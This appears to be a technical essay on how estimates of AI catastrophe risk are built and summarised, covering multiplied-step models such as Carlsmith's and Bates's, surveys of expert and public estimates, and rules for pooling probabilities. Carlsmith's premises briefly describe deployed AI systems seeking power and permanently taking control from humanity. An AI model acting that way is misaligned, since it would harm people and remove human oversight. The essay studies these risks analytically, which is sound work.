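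So the choice between mean and median makes the largest proportional difference for people who think the risk is small. Someone with a median of 0.1% and this much uncertainty could report a number seven times higher by switching to the mean, while someone with a median of 30% would report a number about a quarter higher.

Any distribution that is symmetrical in the logarithm of the odds has a mean below its median when the median is above 50%. Holmes and colleagues give an example with a median of 73.1% and a mean of 69.7%. There, the logarithm of the odds has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving up one standard deviation from the median raises the probability by 15 points, to 88%, but moving down one lowers it by 23 points, to 50%. The average of those two values is 69%, close to the true mean.

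For anyone nearly certain of doom, the chance of survival is the small quantity with the long upper tail. With the width used in the table, a median probability of doom of 99.9% gives a mean of 99.3%. The mean chance of survival is therefore 0.74%, more than seven times the median of 0.1%.

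## Risk models that multiply uncertain steps

Many estimates of AI catastrophe come from breaking the event into steps that all have to happen. The analyst gives each step a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

An analyst who is unsure of the probability of each step is also unsure of their product, usually by a larger factor. Moderate uncertainty about several steps can therefore produce a distribution that spans orders of magnitude.

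### How doubts about the steps add up

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln P = \ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_n.$$

If the steps are independent, so that learning the true value of one would not change the analyst's estimates of the others, the variances of their logarithms (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The product of six steps with the same sigma then has a sigma $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, times as large as each step's. If each step is lognormal with an $R$ of 10, the product has an $R$ of about 280. If all six steps were instead high together or low together, $R$ would be a million.

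The product can also fall by a larger factor than it can rise, because no step can exceed 100%. A step at 60% can rise by a factor of 1.7 at most but fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. Six steps at 60% multiply to 4.7%. Cutting one of them to 6% brings the product down to 0.47%, and raising another to 100% only brings it back to 0.78%. Even with four of the other five at 100%, the product would be 3.6%, still below the original 4.7%.

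### Why the mean of the product doesn't move

It would be natural to conclude that uncertainty about the steps makes the catastrophe less likely. For independent steps it doesn't, if the means of the steps stay the same. Let one step have possible values $x_i$ with weights $v_i$, and another have values $y_j$ with weights $w_j$. Independence means that the pair $(x_i, y_j)$ has weight $v_i w_j$, so the mean of the product is

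$$\sum_i \sum_j v_i w_j \, x_i y_j = \Big(\sum_i v_i x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j w_j y_j\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the product of the two means. The same argument works for any number of steps, so the mean of the whole chain depends only on the mean of each step.

If an analyst puts two steps at exactly 18% each, their product is 3.24%. If the analyst instead gives equal credence to 3% and 33% for each step, independently, both means are still 18%, but the product is 0.09% with a credence of one quarter, 0.99% with a half and 10.9% with a quarter. The mean of the product is still 3.24%, but its median falls to 0.99%.

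Adding uncertainty to the steps of a long chain usually lowers the median of the product. Uncertainty around a fixed mean always lowers the average of the logarithm, and so lowers the geometric mean of the product. As independent steps accumulate, the median tends to settle near the geometric mean. With a single step, however, uncertainty can raise the median above the mean. If an analyst gives 80% credence to a step being 90% likely and 20% credence to its being 10% likely, the median is 90% and the mean is 74%. Multiplying six such independent steps gives a mean of 16% and a median of 5.9%.

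Multiplying best guesses can also be misleading. In that example, six best guesses of 90% multiply to 53%, which is more than three times the mean of the product and nine times its median. If the steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, but the same rule generally doesn't hold for medians or most likely values, except in special cases such as the lognormal.

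### The method's origin in the search for aliens

Sandberg and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where civilisations could arise and the lack of any sign of them. They begin with a toy model that multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilisation at each star. Each factor is treated as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, so each has a mean of 0.1 and the product of the means is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 civilisations on average. If the chance were exactly one in a billion, the probability of a galaxy with no civilisations would be only $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$.

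They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The simulated galaxy was empty in 21% of the runs. The mean number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, but the median falls to about 9 when the factors vary.

For the real Drake equation, they modelled the uncertainty in two ways. First, they repeatedly picked a published value at random for each factor and multiplied the values together, which gave a mean of 53 million detectable civilisations and a median of 100. Second, they used their own distributions for the factors, which gave a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. Multiplying the means of the seven factors in those published distributions gives 27.7 million, close to the simulated mean, as expected from the rule about means.

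The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, but Sandberg and colleagues note that their seven factors weren't enough. Their uncertainty about how often life begins was so much wider than the rest that the result had two peaks. A six-step model of AI risk might not be lognormal either. Sandberg and colleagues treated the factors as independent in their main calculation, and found that two mechanisms that could link them, including life spreading between planets, had only a modest effect.

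### Carlsmith's six steps

For AI, the usual starting point is a report that circulated from 2021, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Its argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
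3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, doing over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's probabilities multiplied to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to about 10%. Using low-end and high-end values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith notes that sampling the premises from distributions narrows that range a bit but misses some kinds of correlation. Both happen because independent draws seldom produce six low values or six high values together, even though all six might well be low if AI is generally easier to control than expected.

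An appendix restates the argument with three premises and again reaches an estimate of about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps did not distort the original estimate, but Carlsmith doubts that rewording removes much bias, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

### A simulation built from 42 people's answers

Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, combined Carlsmith's chain with the resampling method from the Fermi paper. Bates, a health economist who also posted the essay under the name Froolow, had searched for models that assigned probabilities to explicit steps and found Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. Bates wanted to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), given that someone invents it, with no deadline. Bates therefore dropped Carlsmith's first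 premise and added one to exclude cases where people deliberately set an AI a catastrophic task.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, given the ones above it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
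| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| **Product of the averages** | **18.7%** |

These averages are geometric means of odds. Calculating one involves converting each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no usable odds, so Bates changed them to 1% and 99%. The respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, not far from the product.

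Bates then created 5,000 artificial sets of answers, taking the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent, and multiplied the answers in each set. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6% and the mean was 9.65%. Bates made 1.6% the headline figure but put more weight on the shape of the distribution, arguing that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

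Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changes in which statistic is reported, though it looks like the effect of accounting for uncertainty. The simulation didn't lower the mean. A reader predicted that the simulated mean should equal the product of the mean answers to the six questions. Bates calculated this product as 9.74%, compared with 9.65% in the simulation, and attributed the small difference to missing answers.

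The fall from 18.7% to 9.7% comes from averaging the answers to each question with the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean of odds. The ordinary mean is lower for most steps because they had high averages and a few very low answers. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from summarising the finished distribution by its geometric mean of odds instead of its mean.

Bates and several readers disagreed about which statistic gives fair betting odds. But if the simulated distribution is taken literally as a set of possible risks, the 5% of cases with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Those cases alone put the chance above 1.6%.

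The comparison with the Fermi paradox fails here. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the chance that the galaxy is empty, which is about $e^{-N}$ if the expected number of civilisations is $N$. That chance is close to zero for any $N$ above 10 and close to one for any $N$ well below 1, so averaging it over an uncertain $N$ gives a very different answer from using the mean of $N$. For a single AI catastrophe, the overall probability is just the mean risk, and uncertainty around that mean does not lower it.

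Bates's claim about the shape is better supported, though it depends on a few optimistic answers. When Bates followed a reader's suggestion and dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Reducing the six steps to four by merging some of them changed the geometric mean little. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the essay a third prize of 25,000 dollars in its 2023 contest on AI forecasts, but said the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

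### What happens when the steps are correlated

Mixing answers from different people treats the steps as independent. Bates also tried keeping each respondent's six answers together, which preserves any tendency for a person to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout.

| How the answers were combined | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a random respondent | 1.6% | 9.65% |
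| All steps from the same respondent | 2.3% | 17.3% |

For two uncertain steps $X$ and $Y$, writing $E$ for the mean,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \text{Cov}(X, Y).$$

The covariance is positive when high values of one step tend to go with high values of the other. It is zero when the steps are independent, which is why their means can then be multiplied. In Bates's survey, people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others, so the mean of their products was nearly twice the mean calculated by assuming independence.

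Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%. Five of them gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four, for a total of 19. Because these low answers were concentrated in a few people, they reduced the products of only 24% of respondents. If the same 19 answers had been scattered at random across the survey, they would have reduced about 37% of the products. Random scattering would also be expected to give only about 0.3 of the 42 respondents three or more low answers, but three respondents gave that many.

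The geometric mean changes less because it depends mainly on the average logarithm of the product, which stays the same however the answers are shuffled. Correlation affects the geometric mean only through the conversion to odds, which gives extra weight to products near 100%.

Bates considered the correlations too weak to overturn the argument. They were stronger than chance would produce but mostly involved the question about the difficulty of alignment, and Bates thought an error of this size mattered little when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the claim that low-risk worlds are common, but not of the estimate of the mean that assumes independence, because the gap between 9.65% and 17.3% is large for anyone who wants a single probability.

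It is harder to say whether the correlation belongs in the model. It might reflect a fact about the world that affects several steps together, such as how far AI abilities exceed human ones. It might also reflect temperament. Even if that is the only difference between optimists and pessimists, evidence that the optimists misjudged one step should lower our trust in their other answers.

### An optimist and a pessimist

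One reader reduced the problem to two people whose opinions deserve equal weight. The optimist gives each of six steps a 10% probability, for a combined probability of one in a million. The pessimist gives each step 99%, for a combined probability of 94%.

| Calculation | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two final answers | 47% | One of them is right about the whole chain, and it's equally likely to be either |
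| Geometric mean of odds of the two final answers | 0.4% | The best single answer is halfway between them in log odds |
| Mean after mixing the steps independently | 2.6% | Each is equally likely to be right about any step, whatever happens at the others |

The last figure, 2.6%, is $0.545^6$, where 54.5% is the mean of 10% and 99%. If the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right about each of the six steps, independently of the others, there are 64 equally likely combinations. In 63 of them, the optimist is right about at least one step, so the product is below 10%. The combination in which the pessimist is right about every step accounts for more than half of the 2.6% mean. The median is about 0.1%, which is the product when each is right about three steps.

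The geometric mean of odds, by contrast, is a rule for pooling opinions. It doesn't describe what each of the two people is right about.

Full independence seems implausible, because two people who differ this much at every step probably have different overall views of AI. Someone who learned that the pessimist was wrong about the first step would trust the pessimist less about the second. But it would also be surprising if either person were right about every step. An analyst who gave equal credence to the first and last assumptions in the table would have a mean of about 25%. With the same inputs, the mean ranges from 2.6% to 47% depending only on how strongly the steps are assumed to be correlated.

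### Routes that the chain leaves out

A chain of required steps also understates the risk if the catastrophe can happen without one of them. Carlsmith's second premise is that people have strong incentives to build powerful AI, but even without those incentives, someone might build it out of curiosity. His report also leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on AI systems seeking power. A model can allow for other routes to catastrophe by adding what engineers call a leak term, a small probability that the outcome happens in some way the model doesn't describe.

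When several independent routes lead to catastrophe, the probabilities of avoiding them are what multiply. If the routes have probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the risk is

$$1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n).$$

If any one of several routes can lead to catastrophe, the median risk can be higher than the mean. Suppose there are six routes, and each is equally likely to carry a risk of 1% or 40%, independently of the others. The mean risk is 75% and the median is 79%, because the few cases with low overall risk pull the mean down. Bates's finding that low-risk worlds are common therefore depends on the catastrophe requiring a chain of events.

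*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four ways that humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or we might reliably detect and disable systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, and the paper uses this chain of failures to make rough estimates of p(doom).

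An analyst who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a risk of 6.25%. If each chance of failure could equally well be 10% or 90%, and the four are independent, the mean stays at 6.25% but the median drops to 0.81%. If one unknown fact determines whether all four are 10% or all four are 90%, the mean rises to 33%. The speed of AI progress could be such a fact, because faster progress would make a ban harder to arrange and leave less time to learn how to detect dangerous systems.

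*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also splits the risk into four components and gives a single value for each under several scenarios. Its authors knew of no expert estimates for those components, so they made rough guesses based loosely on what various experts had said. These values are enough to show how the scenarios differ. Their product is the mean risk only if each guess is a mean and the components are independent, and it does not give the median.

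### Current practice in models of cyber risk

Analysts have developed more detailed methods for nearer-term harms. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues calculate the expected annual damage in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. They calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of getting through each necessary stage of an attack, such as gaining access to a network and then moving through it.

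For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. They repeated this for several levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest benchmark task an AI could complete, and revised their numbers after discussion. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model prompted to play five different experts.

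The researchers fitted a distribution to each answer. Probabilities got a beta distribution. Unbounded quantities, such as the number of attackers, got a PERT distribution, a relative of the beta whose mean is

$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the lower and upper limits. They treated a best guess as the most likely value, since experts tend to report that when asked for a central figure. Murray and colleagues warn against combining those best guesses directly across factors and experts, because the result wouldn't correspond to any meaningful statistic of the total risk.

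In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) handle correlation differently from Bates. Their Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the factors, and starts again with another random expert. They explain that this preserves correlations between an expert's estimates. Applied to the optimist and the pessimist, this method would give a mean of 47%, not 2.6%.

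The spread of total risk grew with AI ability in almost every scenario. The researchers compared attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with AI that could complete every task in the chosen benchmarks. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' distribution became more heavy-tailed at each level, as expected, since nobody had yet observed an AI at the highest one. The mean increase in risk was above the distribution's 75th percentile. The experts simulated by a language model showed no such pattern and gave narrower ranges, with a smaller increase in total risk. Nine human experts and one scenario are weak evidence for choosing between the two, but the comparison suggests that replacing people with a language model could remove much of the upper tail and so lower the mean.

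The width of a range can strongly affect the mean. In two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell when attackers gained access to AI tools from late 2025. This was partly because the simulated experts thought the tools would hinder skilled attackers. The experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the mean further.

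Under the PERT formula, a lower limit of 0, a most likely value of 10 and an upper limit of 100 give a mean of about 23. Reducing the upper limit to 40 lowers the mean to about 13, although the most likely value is still 10. The rule about products still holds, because it applies when each factor's mean is fixed, and here the mean changes.

Murray and colleagues show the mean and the middle half of the distribution in their main comparisons, but not the median. Readers can tell that a distribution is skewed when the mean falls outside the middle half, but they can't tell how many times larger the mean is than the median. Sandberg and colleagues reported both, so readers can see that the mean was tens of millions of times the median.

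Sampling one expert at a time doesn't capture every dependence. An expert who is unsure how easy the attacks will be should also expect more attackers if they turn out to be easy. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure this link between the probability of success and the number of attackers. Including it would raise the mean, because the covariance would be positive. Murray and colleagues also expect their method to underestimate the total when rare attacks do extreme damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage and not the full spread of possible attacks.

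## Surveys of AI catastrophe estimates and how they are combined

Surveys ask people for a final probability and let them decide how to reach it, whereas Carlsmith and Bates built a probability up from its parts. Whoever reports the survey must then summarise the answers, and their mean and median can be as far apart as they are for one person's uncertainty.

### Surveys from 2026

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its expert panel, whose members include computer scientists, economists and technologists. It put the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate short-term forecasts. For one question, respondents estimated how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within any five-year period. They answered separately for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is still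 only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary gives medians but no means, which limits how readers can use the figures. A forecaster's overall probability is a weighted average of that person's probabilities in the different scenarios. The panel's medians don't necessarily combine this way, because the median expert for slow progress may not be the median expert for rapid progress. The institute avoided a similar problem in estimating AI's share of all catastrophic risk by calculating the share for each respondent and then taking the median, which was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

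In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers cover every cause. Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, while another counted disempowerment only if few or none of our values survived.

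Estimates were higher still at a Harvard book event in March. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience for a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for how likely advances in AI are to wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer beforehand was 40–60%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, was 50.5%.

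Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% range and the mean was 56.9%. Only 35 people had changed their answer, 29 of them upwards. The median rose by 20 points and the mean by about six, even though the median is usually considered the more stable statistic. Because the answers were ranges, the median could only move one whole range at a time, and here the middle answer moved up into the next range.

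Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question without the added assumption. Their median estimate was 10.0%, the mean was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written.

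### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Kauk and the Harvard event both took their question from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the question. The general version, which had no deadline, went to 1,321 people, and their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median answer was 10% for a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI and 5% for a version limited to the next hundred years.

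All the researchers were also asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, machines that outperform people at every task) will one day exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The two question formats produced the same median but differed in the high answers. Perhaps people are less willing to give very high numbers when they have to leave room for four other outcomes.

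In 2022, the mean estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes was 14% and the median was 5%. By 2023, the share of researchers giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance had fallen from 48% to 38%, but the median was still 5%. It stayed the same partly because people like round numbers. So many respondents choose 5% that the distribution can shift by several percentiles without changing the median.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required much more effort from its participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and included superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. They read background material, debated in teams and could earn money for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. In the tournament, extinction meant a human population below 5,000.

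| Median forecast of extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100. Disagreement within the groups was much larger. For 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, with two far below the rest. The 15 general experts on existential risk agreed most closely, but even their estimates differed by one or two orders of magnitude.

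Grace and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for these medians of 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. These intervals show how far the median might move with a different sample of similar people, not how much individual forecasters disagree. A group whose members disagree by a factor of billions can still have a fairly stable median.

Of the 163 forecasters, seven gave a probability of exactly zero. The median of the others was 1.0% by 2100. One analysis converted each forecast into a constant annual risk, which gives a median of 0.0129%, a mean of 0.120% and a geometric mean of 0.0055%. The mean is about nine times the median and 22 times the geometric mean.

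The median carries over from annual risk to the risk for the whole period, but the mean doesn't. An annual risk of $r$ over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 gives a total risk of

$$1-(1-r)^{78},$$

which rises less and less steeply as $r$ grows. Putting the mean annual risk into this formula gives 8.9%, and the true mean of the total risks has to be lower than that. It can't be lower than about 3.5%, given that the highest annual risk was 3.19%, or 92% over the whole period. (The curve lies above the straight line from zero to that highest point, and averaging along the line gives 3.5%.) So the mean forecast was between 3.5 and nine times the median. The four distributions fitted earlier to the tournament's 5th and 95th percentiles had means of 5.2% to 7.6%, inside those limits.

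The institute followed up in April and May 2023 by recruiting people because they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a group of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and a group of 11 "concerned" domain experts. Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The initial medians were 0.10% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group, the 250-fold difference that Lohn cites. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

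### Why the gap is small in one survey and large in another

| Survey | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2026 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 1.0 |
| Harvard audience before the event, 2026 | 40–60% range | 50.5% | about 1 |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | 34% | 1.4 |
| AI researchers, general question, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |
| Tournament, all groups, zeros left out, 2022 | 1.0% | 3.5% to 8.9% | 3.5 to 8.9 |

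These rows show the effect of the 100% ceiling. An answer can be at most four times a median of 25%, but it can be up to 100 times a median of 1%. The rows shouldn't be read as a trend over time, since the events and the respondents differ.

The spread of the estimates also matters. The highest answer at the summit was 19 times the lowest, whereas the tournament's 95th percentile was about 390,000 times its 5th. But only the upper part of that spread has much effect on the mean. Raising every tournament forecast below 0.1% to exactly 0.1% would remove most of the 100-billion-fold range but increase the mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The tournament's mean is far above its median because half the forecasters gave 1% or less while a minority gave tens of percent. The language models' median is also low, but their mean is close to it because hardly any of them gave a high answer.

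### How the choice of respondents affects both statistics

People who put the risk at one in a million rarely make a career of preventing it and are unlikely to attend a summit on it. Their absence removes low answers, which raises both the median and the mean and brings them closer together. The small gap between the mean and median at the summit is therefore partly due to who attended. The sample is filtered further because it includes only people who agreed to share their answers publicly.

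The selection of respondents can affect the median more than the mean. Suppose sceptics all answer 0.12% and concerned respondents all answer 20%. If 40% of respondents are concerned, the median is 0.12% and the mean is 8.1%. If 60% are concerned, the median is 20% and the mean is 12%. The mean changes in proportion to the share of concerned respondents, while the median jumps from one group's answer to the other's when the majority changes. Rosenberg and colleagues report the two groups separately, which is sensible because with 11 people in each, the median of the combined sample could depend on a single extra recruit.

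The tournament's overall median has a milder form of the same weakness because more than half of the participants were superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. One reader of the announcement suggested that experts willing to take part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might make them more receptive to arguments about extinction. The reader proposed personality tests to check this.

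The 2023 researcher survey is the best defended against the charge of selection bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation, sent to about 20,000 researchers, didn't mention risk. About 15% took part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as the full sample, 5%, which is hard to explain if the result came from people already worried about AI being more likely to respond.

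This is a good defence of the median but a weaker defence of the mean. About 10% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest. If their average answer was 50% (a made-up figure), leaving them out would cut the mean from 16.2% to 12.3%, while the median might well stay at 5%.

Wording can affect estimates even more than selection. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. Experts with settled views are probably less suggestible, but how much less is unknown. The tournament's background material listed earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them exactly 5%.

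### Three ways to pool estimates

Pooling rules turn several people's probabilities into one. For $n$ people, the arithmetic mean is the sum of their probabilities divided by $n$, and the median is the middle probability, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even. The geometric mean of odds is

$$o = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \frac{p_2}{1-p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

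It is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so many writers call it "averaging log odds".

The arithmetic mean of the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% is 10.06%. The median is also 10.06%, because the median of two numbers is their average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a lower figure. The odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, and the square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts to a probability of 1.7%, about a sixth of the arithmetic mean.

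Converting to odds is necessary because the geometric mean of the probabilities of an event and the geometric mean of the probabilities of its opposite generally don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of 0.12% and 20% is 1.55%, and the geometric mean of the two corresponding chances of no catastrophe is 89.4%, for a total of 90.9%. Scaling both up so that they total 100% gives a 1.7% chance of catastrophe, the same as the result from odds.

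Changing one input affects the two averages very differently. If the sceptics said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.54%. If the concerned group said 40% instead of 20%, the arithmetic mean would double to about 20%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise only to 2.8%.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

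Advocates of the geometric mean of odds first point to its sensitivity to low estimates. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider with privileged information puts it at one in 1,000. If the insider said one in 10,000 instead, we would want the combined estimate to change noticeably. The arithmetic mean stays at about 5% either way, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 1.04% to 0.33%.

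There is also evidence from forecasts whose outcomes are known. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling methods on about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about geopolitics. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median. A later comparison used the Brier score to measure accuracy on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

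| Pooling rule | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the differences are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule, and an arithmetic mean with those weights did better than a geometric mean of odds without them. Seaver (1978) found hardly any difference between the two means in an experiment where 11 groups of four people answered general knowledge questions. The probabilities were all between 5% and 95%, where the rules seldom disagree by much.

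This evidence only weakly supports using the rule on AI extinction. The Metaculus comparison used probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it couldn't test how to combine one in a million with one in three. Brier scores also barely differ between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% both score almost zero, and finding out which was better would take thousands of comparable events.

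Satopää and colleagues got their best results by "extremising", which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. This pushes the estimate away from 50%, on the theory that individual forecasters are too cautious. A power of 2.5 showed no clear benefit in the Metaculus comparison. Applying the same power to the pooled odds of the sceptics and the concerned group would lower the estimate from 1.7% to 0.004%, which is 30 times lower than the sceptics' own estimate. Extremising may be useful for forecasting elections and border disputes, but using it here would need a separate argument.

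The theoretical case rests on a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose new evidence arrives, and everyone agrees that it multiplies the odds of catastrophe by some factor $L$. Each person's odds are then $L$ times what they were, and so is their geometric mean:

$$(L o_1 \times L o_2 \times \dots \times L o_n)^{1/n} = L\,(o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_n)^{1/n}.$$

With the geometric mean of odds, it makes no difference whether the group pools its estimates before or after updating on evidence. For a likelihood ratio of $L = 10$, the two groups' pooled estimate rises from 1.7% to 14.8% in either order. The order does seem to matter for the arithmetic mean. Pooling first gives 10.06%, which the evidence raises to 53%, while updating first gives 1.2% and 71%, which average 36%.

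But the arithmetic mean is inconsistent only if the two groups keep equal weights. Someone who initially thought the groups equally likely to be right should give more weight to the one that expected the evidence more. If the evidence is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, the concerned group's original estimate makes it 2.8 times as likely overall as it would be in a safe world. The sceptics' estimate makes it 1.01 times as likely. The concerned group's weight therefore rises from 50% to 73%. Averaging 1.2% and 71% with the new weights gives 53%, the same as pooling the original estimates and then updating on the evidence.

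### The case for averaging the probabilities

The main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that one very low estimate can determine a decision. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and a second at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean, which makes it the better option, but only about 5 using the geometric mean of odds. If the second expert said one in a billion instead, the arithmetic mean would hardly change. Under the geometric mean of odds, the gamble would be worth less than the certain 10 even if the prize were 1,000 times larger, although one of two trusted experts still gave it a 10% chance. If the second expert said exactly zero, the gamble would be worthless at any prize. The geometric mean of odds for the full tournament is likewise zero unless the analyst leaves out the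 seven people who answered zero or replaces their answers with some other number, as Bates did with zeros in his own survey.

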